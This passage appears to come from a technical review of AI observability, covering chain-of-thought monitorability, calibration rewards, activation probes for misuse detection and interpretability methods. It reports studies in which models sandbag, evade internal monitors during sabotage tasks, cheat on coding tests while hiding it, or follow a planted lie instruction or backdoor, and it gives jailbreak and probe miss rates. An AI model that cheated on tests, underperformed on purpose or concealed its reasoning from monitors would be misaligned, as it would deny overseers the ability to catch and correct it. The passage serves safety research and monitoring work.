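Sisodia reports that Guan and colleagues found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, in nearly all settings. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and asking follow-up questions improved the results. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not make models materially harder to monitor at the scale of the leading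 models of 2025.

Engels and colleagues at Google used the same evaluations and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the matching ordinary Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter. They suggest this may be partly because DiffusionGemma wrote many blocks of text in these tests, and it still produces the blocks one after another.

One early result turned out to be wrong. In a test of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. For each problem they sampled the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept the problem if the behaviour was more common with it:

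estimated effect = rate with the intervention − rate without it

If the true effect is zero, about half of such estimates are positive by chance. The monitor then had to find evidence of sandbagging in ordinary wrong answers.

The new method uses 60% of the samples to check whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score, so that a lucky draw can't inflate both. From about step 600 of training, too few problems passed this check to report a score. Without those scores, the results no longer show the apparent decline, but they don't show stability either.

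The Anthropic and OpenAI results look contradictory because the tasks differ. A model can adopt a hinted answer without working through the problem, so it has little need to write about the hint. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that are too hard for a model to do without thinking out loud from tasks where it merely tends to do so. They note that faithfulness tests don't separate the two and mostly use simple questions. A low rate of mentioned hints is therefore poor evidence about long tasks, and a good monitorability score on long tasks is poor evidence about small influences on easy decisions.

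### Useful warning or explanation

Korbak and colleagues argue for using this text as one safety layer among several. They list phrases that models have written while misbehaving, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that catches some of these is useful even if the reasoning is incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise calls the text a powerful but fragile tool in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and wants developers to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to release a model.

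Barez and colleagues are more worried about people who treat the text as an explanation. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers using chains of thought relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their main method or for safety. The share was 40% for medical papers, but that sample was small (14 of 35). The figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

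A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation behind the answer. For example, a model may wrongly calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct figure, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. The correct figure must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. In another case, a model said it had added two numbers by the method taught in schools, but its internal computation used a different one.

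The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also recommend keeping the text for monitoring, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both papers.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that calling the tokens "reasoning traces" is a dangerous mistake because it implies that they resemble the steps a person would take. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that the tokens improve performance but argues that what they mean to a reader may have nothing to do with the improvement. It considers relying on them for safety monitoring unwise until someone shows that they correspond to internal computations.

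That demand is stricter than monitoring requires, since a barometer is useful to people who don't know how it works. But a monitor's record on past tests is a weaker guarantee when developers keep changing the models. Without knowing why the text predicts behaviour, nobody can be sure when it will stop.

### How training can spoil the text

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Heavy reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so the written reasoning could drift away from readable English. Developers might also train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content. Even if they reward only the final answer, training that makes the answer sound agreeable may have the same effect on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

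Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how training a model to reason briefly affects its written reasoning. They used a scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), in which a model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). They combined the two ratings into a score out of 4. After 200 steps of this training, GPT-OSS-120B's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

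They then tried to reverse the damage with a different reward. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is:

r(i) = (1/length of o(i)) × [log p(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log((1/n) Σ p(o(i) | x, z(k)))]

The first term is the log-probability of the output given the preceding reasoning. The second averages the output's probability over the reasoning from all n attempts. The reward is zero if the output is equally likely after any of that reasoning, so the model gains only by writing reasoning specific to what it does next. A penalty limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

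This recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the saving in length. Anwar and colleagues also tried it on a small model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests and hide this from a monitor:

| Training | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide cheating | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| With the new reward and penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| With the new reward, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

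The version without the penalty had the highest g-mean², but it flagged a fifth of the honest work and solved fewer problems properly. Even with the penalty, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating, so preventing the damage looks easier than repairing it.

### Measurements on the models of 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning. This was reassuring, because it is hard for a model to keep anything out of reasoning it can't control.

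By September this had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could sandbag without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which describes "a substantial decrease" and lower scores at most output lengths. OpenAI had a commercial reason to play this down, which makes the admission more credible.

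OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from necessity. OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, some of the difference could be due to Astra writing less that a monitor would flag.

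Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI had promised in April to publish monitorability results with future reasoning models, and it did so for Astra even though the results were bad.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, which reduces a model's need to think out loud. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over what is written, which makes a model less inclined to think out loud. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects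 more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

This makes the earlier finding on reinforcement learning a poor basis for confidence about later models. The two don't quite contradict each other, because a model can have the ability to control its text without using it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in December that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, so OpenAI is no longer the only source for this concern.

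### Who can read the reasoning

Most of these experiments give the monitor the model's full reasoning, which a customer may not have. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read all of its reasoning. A company that sells access to a model can return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. In 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary.

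A summary of the reasoning may also leave things out. If it doesn't mention the customer's claim that a colleague had approved the refund, the shop can't tell whether the claim was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary. If the shop has neither the reasoning nor a summary, its trace may still contain a count of reasoning tokens, which indicates how long the reasoning was but not what it covered.

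Not all safety researchers want providers to publish the full text of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against it, because visible reasoning could embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. The company would then be tempted to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make the reasoning less informative to everyone, including the company's own monitors.

Providers can also do the monitoring themselves. OpenAI has added checks for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. These checks are unlikely to help in the kettle case, because an agent that correctly applies an outdated policy isn't misbehaving.

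### Stated confidence and calibration

A model can also report how sure it is, for example by ending an answer with "confidence: 0.8". If such numbers are calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

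Suppose the shop's agent gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error, which here is their average, is 0.1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make calibration worse. It typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

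R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 0.6, but only 0.2 if it states 1. Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

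Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

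| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ordinary model answered 37% of questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would get by stating complete confidence every time. RLCR reduced the error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, its error was 0.21, which is lower than the alternatives but still large. A shop that relied on such a model's stated confidence would first have to check it against the shop's own cases.

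To be useful, stated confidence has to separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. A model that was right 62% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by stating 0.62 for every answer. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR gave a random correct answer a higher confidence than a random wrong one about 69% of the time. The average probability of the ordinary model's answer tokens did slightly better, at 72%, although it was badly calibrated. On the other datasets, RLCR did better, at 68% against 60%.

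Sisodia suggests sending answers with low stated confidence to a person or a stronger model. This could catch a complaint the shop's agent doesn't understand. It would probably have missed the kettle refund, because nothing in the model's input indicated that the retrieved policy was wrong.

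## Reading internal activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, so building one requires white-box access. It can be useful even when the model's text leaves something out, whereas a monitor that reads the model's reasoning or stated confidence depends on what the model writes. In this section, "observability" means how well someone can work out a property of a request, or of the response to it, from the model's activations.

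### How a probe works

Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on an open-weight model and wants to catch customers who try to manipulate it, for example by falsely claiming that a colleague has already approved a refund. Its engineers could build a probe like this:

1. Collect a few thousand customer messages and label each one 1 (manipulative) or 0 (ordinary).
2. Run the messages through the model and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token gives a list of numbers, h.
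3. Fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that a formula gives high scores to manipulative messages and low scores to ordinary ones.
4. Combine the scores of a message's tokens into one score, for instance by averaging them.
5. Choose a threshold above which the message triggers an alert.

The formula for the simplest kind, a linear probe, is:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a token had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1, 0.5 and −2, the sum would be 0.5. With b = 1, the score would be sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −log(score) over the manipulative messages and −log(1 − score) over the ordinary ones. It doesn't change the language model's own weights.

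The threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of ordinary messages that trigger an alert. For a rate of 0.1%, the engineers could score 10,000 ordinary messages not used to fit the probe and pick a threshold that only ten of them exceed. Ten is a small count, so the true rate could easily be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes to write its reply. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. A monitor that reads text has to run a second language model. According to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, this can double the computation if the second model is about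 as capable as the first.

### Short attacks in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to a million tokens in which the harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

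Averaging over tokens fails on such prompts because the ordinary code swamps the attack. An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving some tokens more weight than others:

score = Σ exp(q·y(j)) × (v·y(j)) / Σ exp(q·y(j))

Here y(j) is a processed version of the activations at token j, q determines the token's weight, and v determines how harmful the token looks. Suppose 20 attack tokens each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. They would have 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 6% in a prompt of a million.

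Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely in long texts, because any one of a million ordinary tokens could trigger one. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
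|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
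| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 13.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the new ones by hiding each attack inside a story. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these, but its weighted error was 2.6% because the weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting suits a company that doesn't want to annoy millions of customers, but it makes the last column a poor measure of security.

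The selected probe took less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run as the language models. An attention probe fitted directly on long prompts did slightly better, with an error of 2.4%, but took 22 times as much compute to train. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and reached an error of 2.5%. The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues could not show that any of their best designs was better than the others.

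Combining a probe with a language model can give better results. The probe classifies the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. One version of the pair beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

Google now uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings "informed" this deployment, but Google may not use the selected design. Their tests covered only what users send to the model, and they concede that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

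### Following an agent's run

An agent's run can start out harmless and turn harmful fifty steps later, so a monitor for agents also needs to find the harmful part. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe built for this at the AI company Reflection AI. The Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations at one layer of the company's Beam model and reduces them from 5,120 numbers per token to 64. It then updates a running state of 128 numbers, so each token's score also reflects earlier tokens. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

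To get labels, a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each one. Alfano and colleagues fitted the probe on about a million labelled chunks and tested it on 6,282 traces, which held 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. They compared it with three language models that read the text. Each monitor's threshold was meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless traces in a separate validation set:

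| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

ICP is only slightly better than Kimi K3 on whole traces. It is much better at finding the harmful chunks, though partly because it flags more chunks overall. The comparison is fairer at the stricter 1% setting, where ICP and GLM-5.3 Flash both flagged about 1.6% of harmless chunks. ICP caught 65% of the harmful chunks, and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 37%.

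The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas the language models were general-purpose and were called once per chunk. When Alfano and colleagues tested isolated requests from another collection, all three language models did better than ICP at low false positive rates.

ICP's first alert came in the first harmful chunk in 1,586 (56%) of the 2,828 traces that contained harm. It came in an earlier chunk in 279 traces (10%) and in a later chunk in 795 (28%), and the other 168 (6%) had no alert. A later alert can still help to end an attack, but it may come too late to stop a command that deletes a database.

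ICP needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion by the paper's method of estimating, or 300,000 times as many. The probe still delayed responses, because the serving software held back each piece of text until its score was ready. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of Beam's four graphics chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first text rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip, a fifth, cut the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure Alfano and colleagues give in their summary. But five chips then produced slightly less than four did without the probe, so output per chip fell by about a fifth.

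Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam that the security company Gray Swan had run with an automated attacker. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. ICP flagged 1,171 of these successes before the answer began and another 24 before it ended. It missed the other 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. However, the attacker had worked against Beam without the probe. An attacker that could see which attempts the probe blocked would probably find more ways through.

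### When harmful requests are rare

Most of the refund judge's alarms were false because wrong refunds were rare, and a probe has the same problem with rare harmful requests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%:

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are right = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

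A company that blocked every flagged request would turn away eleven innocent customers for each attacker. If it instead sent the flagged requests to a second check that keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 20 false alerts would remain, making about 81% of the remaining alerts true. The second check would read only 1,090 requests, or about 0.1% of the total, so the company could afford to use a large language model or even a person for it.

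The second check cannot recover the ten harmful requests that the probe missed, and it wrongly clears four or five that the probe caught. The 2% figure is also hard to achieve, because it applies to harmless requests that the probe has already wrongly flagged. The second check might wrongly flag a security researcher's question about an old break-in for the same reason the probe did.

ICP's rates were worse than those in this example. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, ICP flagged 0.56% at its 5% setting. If it caught 94% of attacks, a million such sessions with 100 attacks among them would produce about 94 true alerts and 5,600 false ones, so under 2% of the alerts would be correct. The three language models each flagged between zero and three of the 3,217 sessions when reading them whole, which suggests they would work well as a second check.

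Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage passes suspicious conversations on for further checking, whereas an earlier system would have refused them. The first stage can therefore use little compute and flag some harmless conversations. This and other improvements cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with similar resistance to jailbreaks, and adding linear probes to the text classifiers improved detection further. A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems in which a probe makes the first check.

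### What the labels teach a probe

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may differ from what its builders intended it to detect. If most of the shop's manipulative messages came from one fraud ring that wrote in broken English, a probe could score well by detecting broken English. It would then flag honest customers who write the same way and miss fraudsters who write fluently.

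Alfano and colleagues measured how much the labels matter by fitting the same kind of probe on the same traces, using either a label for each chunk or a single label for whether the trace contained any harm. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. At one training setting, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the probe with trace labels scored 0.64. The probe with trace labels was slightly better at recognising harmful traces as a whole, scoring 0.96 against 0.95.

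Mistakes in the labels also distort the measured results. ICP flagged 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless traces, but 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful traces. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks in harmful traces, many looked harmful to them. Some of the alerts counted as false were therefore probably correct, though nobody measured how many.

The usual test of whether a probe has learned the right thing is to try it on unfamiliar data, as Kramár and colleagues did with long prompts. For ICP, Alfano and colleagues compared fitting on their own synthetic traces with fitting on a mixture that also included traces from deployed systems and outside suppliers:

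| Fitted on | Score on synthetic traces | Score on deployment and supplier traces |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic traces only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

When trained only on synthetic traces, the probe was almost perfect on other synthetic traces and much worse on the rest. Training on the mixture closed about half of the gap, with little downside. But this requires examples of the kinds of traces it will be used on, which nobody has for attacks that don't exist yet. Alfano and colleagues also leave open what would happen if a model tried to evade the probe, or if developers used the probe's scores in training.

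### Recovering facts that the model misreports

The probes for Gemini and Beam give one number for how harmful something looks. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to recover whole statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse". They wrote short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, and looked for these six facts in the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2.

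The method has two parts. Separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods first find which of these each token stands for. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", they find two names and two countries, but not who lives where. For that, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that the activations at such a token are roughly a sum:

activations = part for the word + part for the pairing

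The activations for "Alice" and "Laos" have matching second parts, as do those for "Bob" and "Peru". To locate these parts, Feng and colleagues erased the pairing, so the model could only guess between the two countries. They then worked out which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. Changes along 50 directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space were enough. The probe pairs each country with the name whose activations match it best along those directions.

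Feng and colleagues compared the probes with asking the model about the text. An exact match means a method got all six facts right and added no others. Overlap gives partial credit. It is the number of facts on both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number of distinct facts on either list. A method that listed five correct facts and one wrong one would score 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Exact match, asking | Exact match, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
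|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to lie | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with an instruction to lie | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction to lie was "Always answer the opposite", placed before the text. It made the model's answers far less accurate but barely changed the probes' results. For the last row, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text, to imitate a backdoor. A third test used texts that gave people's sex and occupation. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against stereotypes, for example by describing a female chief executive, but the probes'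 accuracy fell much less. Some of the bias was therefore present before the model answered, in how it paired the words.

Sisodia suggests using such probes for an "internal audit" that would detect made-up answers by comparing them with the model's internal state. The results for short stories show that this is still far off. The model answered perfectly on 93% of the stories and the probes on 55%, so the two must disagree on at least 38% even without any tampering. The probes also recover only what the text says, so in the kettle run even a perfect probe would return the old 60-day limit.

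### Readable information and information the model uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the model itself computes the property or uses it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a model's activations almost always preserve the whole prompt. A powerful enough classifier could therefore extract from the activations any property it could extract from the text, even if the model never computed that property.

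*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a way to check whether a probe is just memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

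| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real labels, but the large network's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because that network could learn almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

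High probe accuracy, like a judge's high agreement rate, means little when most of the correct answers are "no". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to test whether models track which objects are in which box as a story moves them around. If the story mentions 21 objects and a box holds three, a probe that always answers "not present" is right 86% of the time. The paper warns that this can inflate its accuracy figures, but still concludes that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently keep the overall state in its activations.

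In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) responded to such doubts by training models on text from an artificial world of movements on a grid. They knew exactly what process produced the text, so they could test whether the models represented the hidden facts behind it, and they found strong evidence that the models did. Nobody has a comparable description of the process behind ordinary text.

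None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. In 2022, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* noted that probes had found signs that language models track the state of the world, but tests of the models' predictions suggested that they either lacked this information or ignored it. *Probes and Validity*, a set of research notes, states that control tasks address memorising, but only changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour can show whether it uses the information.

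A misuse monitor can work without this evidence, as can a monitor of written reasoning, but someone who wants to know why the shop's agent refunded the wrong order needs it. A probe might show that the correct order number was readable in the activations, but the agent could have based its choice on something else.

Feng and colleagues ran such a test. In texts about three people, they swapped the activations of two names along the fifty pairing directions and changed nothing else. The model then usually answered as if the two people had exchanged countries, so it does use those directions. But when they probed how well the names and countries matched along the same directions, the results did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though the model was using that distinction.

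## Explaining internal computation with features, circuits and interventions

When Feng and colleagues swapped the activations of two names, they already knew which relationship they wanted to test. An engineer investigating the shop's wrong refund wouldn't know this in advance, and would have to find the internal values that mattered, work out what each one represents, and show how they combined to produce the choice of order. Interpretability researchers call such a set of connected values a circuit. In this work, "observability" means how well someone can reconstruct the steps of a computation from a model's activations. Reconstructing them nearly always takes experiments as well as reading the activations.

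### Neurons and features

Neural networks often seem to use one neuron for many unrelated concepts, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. This makes single neurons, the obvious place to start, hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but any one text involves only a few of them. Each concept can therefore have its own pattern of activity across many neurons, which researchers call a direction, and these patterns can overlap.

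Suppose a layer had only two neurons and had to represent three concepts:

refund = (1, 0)

parcel = (0.6, 0.8)

kettle = (−0.6, 0.8)

The first neuron responds to refunds and parcels, and the second to parcels and kettles, so neither has a single meaning. Activations of 1.2 and 1.6 could come from 2 × parcel or from 1.2 × refund + 1 × parcel + 1 × kettle. The arithmetic doesn't determine which explanation is right, but the first uses only one concept.

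A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this preference for few concepts to real activations. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, d(i), and rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ Σ f(i) d(i)

Here f(i) is the strength of feature i, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the sum while keeping the number of active features low. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 16 or 50 active features per token.

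The features have no labels at first, so researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have a person or a language model describe what those passages have in common. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new passages. If the predictions correlate well with the real activations, the description is a good account of when the feature is active, though it may still be wrong about how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

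### Measuring what a feature does

To find that out, researchers change the feature and run the model again:

effect = output's score with the feature changed − output's score in the normal run

Engineers can suppress a feature by setting its strength to zero, or steer the model by adding more of the feature's direction. Suppose the shop's agent has to choose between two orders, and the token for the wrong one scores 5 while the token for the right one scores 4. At a temperature of 1, with no other likely tokens, the agent picks the wrong order 73% of the time. An engineer then suppresses one feature, and the wrong order's score falls to 3.5, an effect of −1.5. The chance of picking the wrong order drops to 38%.

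If changing a feature doesn't affect the answer, the model may still have used that feature, because another one may produce the same effect. The same problem arose with the agent that searched twice and found the old returns policy both times. A large change can also push the activations into a state the model never normally reaches, where almost any change might alter the answer. Careful experimenters therefore compare their change with one of the same size in a random direction.

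Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so suppressing them one at a time takes about 459,000 runs. Attribution estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. A neuron with an activation of 8 and a sensitivity of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.08. One with an activation of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 has an attribution of 1, so it probably matters more to this answer. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so it may be wrong about the effect of suppressing a neuron completely.

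### Monitor and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Choi and colleagues called their 2024 tool, Monitor, an "observability interface", an early explicit use of "observability" for a model's internals. Monitor ranks neurons by activation or attribution, groups those with similar descriptions, and lets the user suppress or strengthen a group. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk that December, Steinhardt said the neuron descriptions were at or slightly above human quality and took little compute to produce, because models with 8 billion parameters could write them.

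In Transluce's best-known example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and chose 9.11. Monitor found groups of neurons unrelated to decimals, including some for the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Either could explain the error, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The model answered correctly when these neurons were suppressed.

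A user who commented on Transluce's launch letter reported a similar repair. Llama's answer had been that "berry" has no r's. The user found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. After suppressing those neurons, the user got the correct answer of two.

One corrected answer is weak evidence for either of these explanations. The question about 9.8 has only two possible answers, so many disturbances could turn the wrong one into the right one. A better test would be to suppress the same neurons across many comparisons, including some that the model already gets right, and then do the same with random neurons.

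### Attribution graphs

Monitor lists neurons that influence an answer without showing how they influence each other. An attribution graph is meant to show this too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic build one in five steps:

1. Train sparse features to imitate what the model's neurons do in every layer.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
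3. Hold fixed the pattern of which tokens draw information from which earlier ones. The influence of one feature on another then involves only multiplication and addition, so a program can calculate it exactly.
4. Remove the features that hardly affect the answer, and group the rest by meaning.
5. Change some of the features in the real model and check that the output moves as the graph predicts.

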